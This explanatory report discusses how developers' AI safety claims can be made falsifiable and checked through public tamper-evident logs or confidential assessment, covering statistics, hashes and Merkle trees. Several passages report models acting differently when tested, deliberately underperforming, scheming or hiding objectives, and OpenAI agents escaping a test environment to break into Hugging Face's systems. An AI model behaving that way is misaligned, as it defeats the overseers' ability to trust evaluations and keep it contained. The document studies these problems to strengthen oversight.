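# Public, Falsifiable Logs of AI Safety Claims and Confidential Assessment

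## Safety claims and the two ways of checking them

A safety claim is a developer's statement that an AI system, a safeguard or a company practice has a stated safety property. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, make such claims whenever they release a model. They also hold most of the evidence: the test questions, the model's answers and the record of what went wrong. Outsiders can check a claim in two broad ways. The first is to press the developer to word the claim precisely enough that others can show it to be false, and to enter it in a public log. A public log is a published, dated record that accepts new entries and in which nobody can change or remove an old one unnoticed. The second is to rely on a confidential assessment, in which a government body or an auditor examines non-public evidence and may not publish all of it. Confidential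 assessments of AI models already take place, while public logs of AI safety claims exist mainly as proposals and prototypes.

### Where the claims appear and who relies on them

Most safety claims reach the public in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic publishes a card with each release and risk reports on a separate schedule. A risk report is a developer's account of the evidence on current risk, including evidence that points to danger, and Anthropic's reports cover all its models together. In the September card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from an earlier rating of very low. The card refers to the August risk report for the reason, a set of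 incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which capabilities they would consider dangerous, how they will test for them and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies have published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Much of a framework consists of pledges about future conduct. Nobody can test a pledge on the day a company makes it, but the company's later statement that it kept the pledge is a safety claim like any other.

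*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark score as a safety claim only when someone uses it to argue that a model is safe enough to release or that a safeguard is adequate. By this definition, many numbers in these documents are descriptions, not safety claims. One of the paper's examples of a safety claim is the statement that an external red team, a group hired to attack a system and find its faults, found no help with weapons of mass destruction "above threshold". To judge that statement, a reader needs the testing protocol, the threshold and the reason for choosing it. According to the paper, developers almost never publish the protocol or the reason.

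People still rely on such statements, often because they have nothing better. According to Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, the statements shape procurement, outside oversight and policy, although its audit found only 21% of 61 published claims directly verifiable. Regulators, auditors and the public consult the frameworks to learn what a developer has promised (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026), and the European Union and California now attach legal duties to them. Campaigners read them too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies, recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. Customers see safety claims in advertising. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI tells them they can delegate tasks to the model with greater confidence, and cites as one reason a test in which the new model went beyond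 its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for its predecessor without production safeguards.

### One claim, checked in public and in confidence

Suppose a developer states that its model, with its safeguards on, gives harmful help in at most 0.1% of requests of a defined kind, for example requests for working code to break into a company's network. The safeguards are whatever the developer adds around the model, such as standing instructions that the user never sees and classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen requests and answers.

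A public log entry for this claim should give the date, the exact version of the model, the safeguards, the definition of the requests, the rule for grading an answer as harmful, and the result. If the developer also publishes the test requests, a reader with access to the product can repeat the test. If the true rate is 0.1%, 10,000 requests drawn the same way should yield about ten harmful answers. A reader who counts thirty has a result that chance would produce less than once in a million attempts, and can publish it for others to repeat. A single harmful answer, however alarming, does not refute the claim, because the claim allows for one in a thousand. Nor do failures found by a skilled attacker, unless the definition of the requests covers that sort of attack.

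When some requests are too dangerous to publish, the developer can log a hash of the file that contains them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes and does not reveal its content. Readers can no longer repeat the test exactly, but they can write their own requests to fit the definition, though others may dispute whether they do. If the original file is ever released, readers can use the hash to check whether the developer swapped it. They cannot tell from outside how many times the developer ran the test before arriving at its figure, or whether the model behind the product is the one it tested.

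A regulator with confidential access can have its staff read the dangerous requests and every answer, regrade a sample, switch off the safeguards to learn how much of the result depends on them, and compare the test requests with what real users ask. They might discover that the developer ran the test five times and reported the best run, or wrote all the requests in English, which would make the claim weaker than it looks. The public would learn this only if the regulator were free to disclose it and chose to. If the regulator announces only that it is satisfied, everyone else has to trust the regulator's competence and independence instead of trusting the developer.

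Measured rates of harmful answers can depend heavily on the test conditions. Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 single harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, and with no standing instructions, the model's answers did not facilitate the harm in 94.67% of cases. On claude.ai, the consumer website, where Anthropic supplies such instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The harmful rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference for the same model. Anthropic graded strictly, counting some answers that discouraged drug use as harmful because they contained procedural detail. It also ran both tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so neither figure bears directly on a claim about a system with all its safeguards on.

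For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also tested the model without system-level safeguards. It selected conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Either company's failure rate probably overstates the rate of harm in ordinary use, but it would be a guess to assume that the safeguards left out of the tests bring that rate below 0.1%.

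### Verifiable claims before 2024

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) set out an influential early version of the idea that developers should be held to claims others can test. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019, and its contributors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had little means of comparing them with what the organisations did. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims instead, by which they meant "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear".

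A claim is falsifiable if it is clear in advance which observation would show it to be false and someone can test it. The report's sample claims vary widely in how falsifiable they are. An outside specialist could try to refute the claim that a developer's cloud services are secure, but it is hard to think of an observation that would refute a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests. The report identifies vagueness as perhaps the most critical obstacle, because developers often make claims that are too loose to assess with the little information they release.

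It gives three reasons for wanting something better. First, people affected by AI, and those who represent them, deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers tell them. Second, customers and governments can demand more once claims can be checked. Third, a company that cannot see whether its rivals are careful has a motive to cut corners before they do, so a credible way to prove good conduct also benefits the company that has to provide the proof.

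The report proposes both ways of checking. It recommends paying outsiders who find flaws, and publicly funding computing power so that academics can test industry's claims. It also proposes giving third-party auditors privileged, secured access to private information. The contributors accepted that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold commercial secrets, personal data and details that could help someone misuse a system, but worried that developers would also use these reasons to evade scrutiny.

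Brundage and colleagues took the form of argument behind the safety case from nuclear power, aviation and defence. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an explicit argument linking the two. In a safety case for the invented model, the top claim might be that the model is acceptably safe to offer to the public. The 0.1% result would be one piece of evidence for that claim, and the argument would have to include reasons to think the tested requests represent the ones that matter. Brundage and colleagues did not think verification would be enough. They noted that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

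### The Seoul transparency clause

In May 2024, an agreement between companies and governments distinguished between public and confidential evidence. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and METR counts four that joined later. In clause VII, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise public transparency about how they carry out the other commitments, except where this might "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate" to the benefit for society. They also promise to share the details they cannot publish with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they are headquartered, "as appropriate".

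Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* remarked that the exceptions limit the promise. How much they limit it depends partly on how the clause is read. If the proportionality test applies to both exceptions, a company must weigh even an increase in risk against the public benefit of disclosure. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk justifies withholding information. The clause also does not name anyone to decide whether an exception applies, so each company decides for itself.

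Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, considered how the clause could apply to information about a model still to be trained. On security, a company could tell the public whether it considers its protections sufficient, and tell its government which steps it has taken and which of five recognised security levels it has reached. Training dates are a harder case, because publishing them could alert competitors to a release but would also give schools, job centres and outside evaluators useful warning. Belfield stresses that commercial sensitivity alone does not settle such cases, because the clause requires weighing it against the benefits of disclosure. By that reasoning, the invented developer could share its dangerous requests and the model's answers only with the government, but would struggle to justify withholding the number of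 requests or the grading rule from the public.

A year after Seoul, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed making a similar arrangement law. The largest developers would have to publish a framework and a system card, with redactions for sensitive information, and lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. That ban can be enforced only if a developer has made a definite statement that can be compared with the facts.

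### Three separate questions

A check of the 0.1% claim can cover whether the developer made the claim, whether it ran the test as described, and whether the claim is true. Confirming one of these does not confirm the others.

It can be hard to check whether a developer made a claim, because developers revise their documents. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, traced 710 individual undertakings across successive versions, and checked whether a reader could learn what had changed from the developer's own account of each revision. For 64% of the material changes, a reader could not. The figure falls to 30% if it is enough for the account to mention the undertaking or its general class, even without the substance or direction of the change. Developers had also altered the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label. A language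 model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, so the percentages are approximate, but the finding about the nine files does not depend on that coding. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain changes of approach in public updates. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of its Astra card, but readers have to trust OpenAI not to alter the log, which they would not have to do with a public log in the full sense.

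That change log also records a correction OpenAI made on 22 September 2026, nineteen days after it published the card. OpenAI changed the model's values on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because the earlier runs were misconfigured. A tamper-proof log would have preserved the mistaken values. To catch such an error, or a deliberate deception, someone has to repeat the test, inspect the records of the run or obtain technical proof of what the computer executed. For the invented claim, they would have to establish that the safeguards were on and that the developer counted every request.

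A test can run exactly as described and still mislead about how the model behaves in use. The requests may be easier than those that determined attackers send. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This caution applies to the 0% in OpenAI's launch post, and it would apply to the invented 0.1%, which describes only the requests somebody thought to test. A regulator who can study real traffic has a better basis than a reader of the log for extending the figure to next month's users, but both are still making an inference.

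## What makes a safety claim falsifiable

To be falsifiable, a safety claim needs seven parts: the exact version of the system, the property, a threshold, a test procedure, the conditions, a period of validity, and a statement of who can run the test. "Our model almost never helps hackers" is not falsifiable, because "almost never" is not a specific rate. A precise figure for a model that only the developer can use is not falsifiable either, because nobody else can test it. A claim with all seven parts may still be false, but people who doubt it can check.

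### From "robust safeguards" to a testable claim

Suppose a developer writes that its model "has robust safeguards against cyber misuse". If a user extracts attack code the next day, the developer can reply that "robust" never meant "perfect", and nothing in the original wording contradicts that reply.

The first step in making a vague safety claim falsifiable is to name a specific property, as in "The model does not provide working code for breaking into a network." A single bad answer would refute this claim, so no developer with millions of users could honestly make it. A more realistic claim would include a threshold, such as "The model provides such code in at most 0.1% of requests."

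A harm rate depends on which requests are tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists four things besides the model that affect the measured rate: how the testers try to elicit harm, how they score the answers, what sort of attacker they assume and how they sample. The developer therefore has to state the conditions, for example single requests in English, sent through the API with the safeguards on, by people who say plainly what they want. It also has to state how requests are written, sampled and graded, and what result would count against the claim. Under these example conditions, the claim clearly excludes disguised requests and long conversations, which "robust safeguards" seemed to cover.

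A safety claim also needs to specify a version and dates, because developers can change a model, or the classifiers around it, without changing the product's name. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a reporting standard that would require academic studies of AI to name the specific model version they evaluated and, where it applies, the status of its reasoning mode, a setting in which the model works through a problem before it answers. A log entry needs to identify the safeguards just as specifically. It also needs an end date, or a rule that the claim lapses when the developer changes anything listed in the entry.

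Finally, someone outside the company must be able to run the test. A developer that closes the accounts of people who send harmful requests makes its own claim untestable, so the entry should give testers permission. The final version might read:

"From 1 March to 31 May, version 4.2 of the model, served through the API with classifier version 7, responds with working intrusion code to at most 0.1% of single English requests that follow the published writing rule. The published grading rule determines which responses count as working intrusion code. Any registered customer may test this claim. Five or more failures in 1,000 randomly chosen requests count against it."

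How much access a tester needs depends on the property being tested. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each one's number of queries, computing capacity and access to the audited model's internals. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the internals for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting that a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both tasks used small classifiers built for the experiment, so the results may not carry over to commercial products. Still, estimating a failure rate resembles the first task more than the second, and outsiders can do it if they are allowed enough queries.

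Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS require similar precision. Authors would list every frontier safety claim in a paper, along with its scope and the materials needed to check it. If they could not share those materials even in confidence, they would have to narrow the claim and could no longer use it to argue that a model falls below a danger threshold.

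A precise claim can also fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The seven parts answer the first two questions but not the third. For example, they do not show that a low failure rate on plainly worded requests justifies calling the safeguards robust.

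### How many published claims pass

Few published claims come close to this standard. In the 2026 audit, Chaudhury checked whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. Chaudhury scored the claims on a custom six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of them, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to the evaluation context.

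A developer can fix ambiguous wording and incomplete protocols by writing more, though it may have reasons to stay vague. Missing access is harder to fix, because the context may include private test questions, internal tools or a version of the model that customers never use. A confidential assessor could examine these. Chaudhury also proposes a disclosure standard aimed at the failures the audit found.

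The audit is a proof of concept that covers only 61 claims. Even if they were a random sample of all such claims, the true share of verifiable ones could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. Readers cannot tell from the published material whether the 79% of audited claims that were not verifiable are true or false.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* found a similar weakness in a larger and different sample of 412 claims, taken from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from the benchmark project HELM. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of all the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsupported. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported. The two audits do not confirm each other's figures, because "well supported" and "directly verifiable" are different tests, but in both only a minority of claims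 came with enough evidence.

### How many trials the 0.1% claim needs

Suppose the developer's test produces no harmful answers. If each request independently has probability p of producing one, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support "at most 0.1%" at 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce a clean run no more than 5% of the time. Setting 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, so the developer needs about 2,995 requests without a harmful answer.

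Medicine has long used this calculation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* applies the same formula to small trials of new therapies. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut that drug-safety specialists use, called the rule of three. If n patients are observed and none has an adverse event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. A developer with 1,000 answers without a failure can therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, but not that it is at most 0.1%.

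Each failure raises the number of trials the developer needs:

| Harmful answers found | Trials needed to support "at most 0.1%" at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

A model passes reliably only if its true failure rate is well below the rate the claim permits. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it gets through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it does so 74% of the time.

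Refuting the claim can take fewer trials. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tester who sends 1,000 requests should expect one harmful answer. The probability of five or more is about 0.4%, so finding five is good evidence that the claim is false. Two or three would be inconclusive. The test also misses many false claims. If the true rate is 0.3%, three times the stated limit, 1,000 requests will produce five or more harmful answers only about 18% of the time.

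The 0.4% figure applies to one tester. If 100 people each send 1,000 requests to a model whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of them finds five failures by luck. If only that person publishes, a true claim will look false. Testers can avoid this by registering their tests beforehand and pooling the results. The pooled 100,000 requests would also give a much better estimate of the failure rate than any one tester could get alone.

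These figures assume that the requests are independent and the grading is reliable. A thousand small variations on ten requests carry much less information than a thousand separate requests. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends that readers of any report of zero events ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the developer's grader misses half of all harmful answers, 3,000 trials with no harmful answers detected support only the claim that the rate of harmful answers is at most 0.2%.

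### Claims that a model cannot do something

One reproducible success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something. Such a claim is hard to support, because even a thousand failures may mean only that the testers did not know how to bring out the ability.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three assumptions needed to conclude that a model is safe because testers failed to make it do something dangerous. First, the testers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. Second, a model that fails their proxy tasks, the safer exercises that stand in for dangerous ones, is also unable to do the dangerous tasks. A model that could reach the dangerous result by a route the proxy does not test would pass as harmless. Third, the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. For misuse, this may require more access than an attacker has, such as a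 version without safety training and permission to fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples).

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since experts can study what malicious people know and do. They see no clear way to justify them for a model that acts on its own. Such a model might find methods no human tester considered, or deliberately underperform on tests. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to react before the dangerous ability emerges. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate.

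Instead of writing in a log that "the model cannot plan a network intrusion", the developer could report that five security specialists, each with 200 hours and a version of the model without safety training, could not get it to complete any of 40 listed tasks. A regulator with the same access can then try to get the model to complete one. The entry does not rule out success by a sixth specialist or with techniques invented later.

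For some properties, even skilled testing of this kind is not enough. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective during tests produces the same results as a model that has none, so more such tests do not distinguish them. They think behavioural tests can show that a capability is present or put bounds on bias, but cannot show the absence of deception. For that, they want evidence from inside the model. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. However, they note that outside verifiers usually lack the access such work requires, and that the methods are not yet mature enough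 to verify these claims on their own.

A measured rate has the same problem when a model behaves differently under test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A model schemes (covertly works against its instructions) in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims a rate of at most 10% in use. If separate evidence indicates that the test setting lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, so the claim is false even though the test result is correct.

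Averaging over more tests does not help, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average, over equal numbers of tests in each, as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. Someone has to measure the two settings separately. An upper limit from testing applies to ordinary use if the test conditions push the model towards harm more strongly, but the developer has to give evidence that they do.

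### Claims about rare catastrophes

Claims about very rare harms are hard to test because they require so many trials. Supporting a claim of at most one catastrophic answer in a million requests takes about three million trials without one, and the observation that refutes the claim might be a real catastrophe.

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should sway someone who is unsure whether a model has a given harm rate or half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and possible rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is 77% as likely from the worse model as from the better one, so it is barely evidence. By Kaur's formula, it would take about 4,600 prompts to make a clean result a tenth as likely from the worse model. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts are enough.

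With at most 100,000 trials, the method is not useful for harm rates below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, because a clean result cannot even halve the odds that the model is the worse of the two. Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with these limits and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. It is not known whether any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare.

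Better attackers can provide more evidence than longer lists of prompts. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate, by Kaur's calculation. The percentages are illustrative, and measuring them for a real team would require models already known to be dangerous or safe. A high attack success rate alone is a poor reason to choose a team, because a team that succeeds against nearly every model, safe or not, produces no useful evidence when it fails.

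A developer can also break a catastrophe into steps and test each barrier, but this gives limited assurance unless the barriers fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes an earlier result for systems whose components have passed every test. Suppose harm requires both the model and a separate classifier to fail, and each has passed 1,500 tests. Without assuming independence, the developer can bound the chance of joint failure at about 0.1%, the same as if it had run 3,000 tests on one barrier. Showing that the failures were independent would lower the bound to about one in a million. Nearly all the reassurance would come from the independence assumption, so the claim has to state that assumption and offer evidence for it. A phrasing that gets past both the model and the classifier would be evidence against independence.

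### Claims about conduct inside the company

Outsiders cannot see whether staff finished a test before release or followed the company's own safety framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* used public evidence to score the conduct of 16 companies against eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 52% overall, but only 17% for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security. Because the scores rest on what companies disclosed, a zero could mean either that a company had excellent security it never described or that it had none.

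*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) includes a criterion for how likely a company is to comply with its own framework. The paper suggests that graders use surveys, structured workshops or audits. Only the auditors would see confidential information and speak to key staff.

Whether a safety claim can be tested also depends on the terms of access. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

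A developer can make a claim about its conduct easier to refute by naming an outsider who would know whether it is true. "We tested the model thoroughly" is too vague for anyone outside the company to contradict. One sample claim from Brundage and colleagues is a promise to evaluate risks with "appropriately qualified third parties". After a release, a hypothetical developer could instead report that a named security firm had access to version 4.2 from 3 to 14 February and delivered its findings before the release on 1 March. The firm can contradict this report if it is free to speak.

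### Risk reports, safety cases and accurate logs that mislead

The claims discussed so far are ones a developer chooses to make. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that outsiders need the evidence a developer would rather leave out. Redwood wants companies to publish risk reports on current and near-term catastrophic risks. A report would include incidents, security failures, broken pledges, interviews with employees and cases where the evidence is too thin to rule out a danger. It would not have to end with a specific claim about the level of risk.

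Redwood's main objection to safety cases is that staff whose task is to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to think so. Redwood also expects that a company would very likely go ahead without a good case, which puts staff under pressure to make a poor one look convincing. It considers current safety policies too weak and vague for compliance to show much. Because experts disagree sharply about the risks, it thinks they would gain more from the evidence than from the company's verdict.

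The essay addresses the objection that developers should bear the burden of proof. On this view, if companies only have to report evidence of danger, they can avoid looking for it, and public debate starts from "there's no compelling evidence for risks" instead of from the companies' failure to show safety. Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden, but doubts that a badly argued safety case would provoke strong action. It also thinks that focusing on safety cases would make employees less likely to search for signs of risk. It would accept a risk report that included both a safety case and criticism of that case. Outside reviewers without conflicts of interest would also comment on the report and say whether the company's redactions removed important evidence.

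This is a forecast of how companies and their staff will behave, and Redwood offers no experiment to support it. Anthropic's August risk report, which gave the reasons for a higher risk rating, fits the forecast, but one company's report is weak evidence. The worry about selection is still well founded, and it applies to a public log of narrow claims as much as to a safety case, because a log can mislead even if every entry is accurate.

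Readers can misunderstand the 0.1% claim even if it is true. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of obtaining at least one harmful answer. A reader might take 0.1% as the chance that a determined attacker succeeds, and the developer may be content to leave that mistake uncorrected.

Claims that compare one version of a system with another can also mislead. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes marginal safety claims, which developers can use when they cannot quantify safety in absolute terms, such as the claim that a system is at least as safe as the version before it. Any test of this claim must allow some margin of error. If the margin is 0.1 percentage points, ten successive releases can each satisfy the claim while the failure rate rises by a full percentage point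 in total.

What the developer leaves out can also mislead readers. The log may have no entry for long conversations, for languages other than English or for a security breach in April, or the developer may publish only the favourable runs of a test. Checking the entries one by one will not expose these omissions, because none of the entries is false.

A risk report can fill these gaps, but it is hard to refute if it makes no specific claims. The developer can log a claim about the report's completeness, for example that it lists every security breach and every unauthorised model action that the company knew of on 1 June, with both terms defined. One missing incident would refute the entry, if someone who knows of it is able to say so.

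## How a public log prevents silent changes

A precise claim loses much of its value if the developer can reword it after someone has refuted it. A well-built log lets anyone who saved a few dozen bytes on an earlier visit detect such a change, though no log can stop whoever runs its computer from editing the file.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A reader who saved the hash of a 200-page system card can check years later whether a copy matches the original.

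A developer can commit to a file without releasing it by publishing only its hash. Suppose the developer of the invented model logs the hash of a file of 3,000 test requests on 1 February, runs the test, and releases the file in June. If the hashes match, the file existed in this form by 1 February, but the developer could still have tried the test in January.

Short contents need extra care because a reader can guess them and check each guess against the logged hash. If the developer logs the hash of the word "pass", a reader can hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matches. If the developer logs the hash of the number of harmful answers in 3,000 trials, a laptop can hash all 3,001 possible counts in well under a second. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), which describes a prototype for keeping AI audit records, warns that hashes do not make such guessable fields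 confidential.

To make guesses hard to check, the developer draws a random value r of, say, 32 bytes and publishes H(r ‖ "pass"), the hash of r and the word joined together. Someone testing the guess "pass" then has to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values of r. To open the commitment, the developer publishes r and "pass", and anyone can recompute the hash.

The developer has to keep the original safe until it opens the commitment. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, which explains how to build a log of encryption keys, notes that nobody can tell whether an operator has lost an original or is hiding it. A developer could also log one commitment to "pass" and another to "fail", then open whichever suits it. Readers would see both commitments in the log, but they also need a rule that each one names its test and the date the developer will open it.

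### One root for the whole log

After each addition, the operator of a log could publish a single hash of its entire contents, but a reader who wanted to check one entry would have to download all of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify one for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

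```
                     root
              /                \
         H(1–4)                H(5–8)
         /    \                /    \
    H(1–2)    H(3–4)      H(5–6)    H(7–8)
     /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
    h1  h2    h3  h4      h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, and H(3–4) is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together. Before hashing, the operator puts one marker byte in front of each entry and a different one in front of each pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The operator then signs the root, the number of entries and the time. A reader who keeps the signed root can later prove what the operator published.

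Suppose entry 3 is the claim that the model gives harmful help in at most 0.1% of requests. A customer who has the text of entry 3 and the signed root needs only three more hashes, h4, H(1–2) and H(5–8), to check that the claim is in the log. The customer hashes the text to get h3, combines it with h4 to get H(3–4), combines that with H(1–2) to get H(1–4), and combines that with H(5–8). If the result equals the signed root, the claim is in the log. The three supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof and take up 96 bytes.

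Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each they total 640 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes, the expected 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries in a prototype that logs the actions of AI agents on a user's own computer.

A reader needs a consistency proof, not just an inclusion proof, to check that the log still contains everything it contained last month. Suppose the reader saved the signed root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of H(1–4) and H(5–6). When the log reaches eight entries, the operator supplies H(1–4), H(5–6) and H(7–8). The reader hashes H(1–4) with H(5–6) and checks the result against the saved root. The reader then hashes H(5–6) with H(7–8) to get H(5–8), hashes H(1–4) with that, and checks the result against the new root.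 If both match, the first six entries have not changed.

If the operator had changed "0.1%" to "1%" in entry 3, then h3, H(3–4), H(1–4) and the root would all be different. The consistency proof would fail whichever H(1–4) the operator supplied, because the old value fails against the new root and the new value fails against the old root. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

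*Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) describes how an accidental one-bit change in 2021 led Chrome to retire a public log. Google's monitoring found that a single bit had flipped in the hash of one entry, at about position 65.6 million, and other observers had noticed it too. To repair the log, its operator would have had to find an input that produced the damaged hash, which is computationally infeasible.

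In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. He traced two to cosmic rays, one to a security compromise, and most of the rest to how operators built or ran their logs. Checks designed to expose dishonest operators have instead caught what Ayer calls "innocent operational mistakes". The same accidents would happen to a log of AI safety claims. Developers should therefore enter each claim in more than one log, and readers should not treat a failed proof as evidence of fraud until they know its cause.

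### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

When a browser connects to google.com, it uses a certificate to check that it has reached Google and not an eavesdropper. The certificate is a file in which a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, vouches that an encryption key belongs to the site. One compromised authority can endanger users of sites that have never dealt with it.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's report on the breach (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for Google, which attackers used for weeks to intercept traffic from 298,140 internet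 addresses, 95% of them in Iran, before someone posted it publicly on 28 August. DigiNotar went bankrupt, and ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* criticises it for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities about the breach.

Investigators could not determine from DigiNotar's own records how many false certificates existed. They identified 531, but DigiNotar had kept its log files on servers that the intruder controlled, and they found evidence of tampering. The lack of a suspicious entry therefore did not show that nothing had happened. Any record has this weakness if only the party under suspicion keeps it, as with OpenAI's change log.

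Google engineers began work on Certificate Transparency after the breach. *RFC 9162* specifies an experimental second version of the protocol, but current logs use the first version, which has the same kind of tree. Anyone can submit a certificate to a log, but to keep out spam, the certificate must trace back to an authority that the log recognises. The submitter receives a signed timestamp, the operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.

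Monitors download every new entry and look for certificates that should not exist. Google, for example, can look for google.com certificates that it never ordered. Auditors check whether each signed root is consistent with earlier ones and whether the log's operator has kept the promises in its timestamps. A monitor can do both jobs, and browsers can do some of the auditing.

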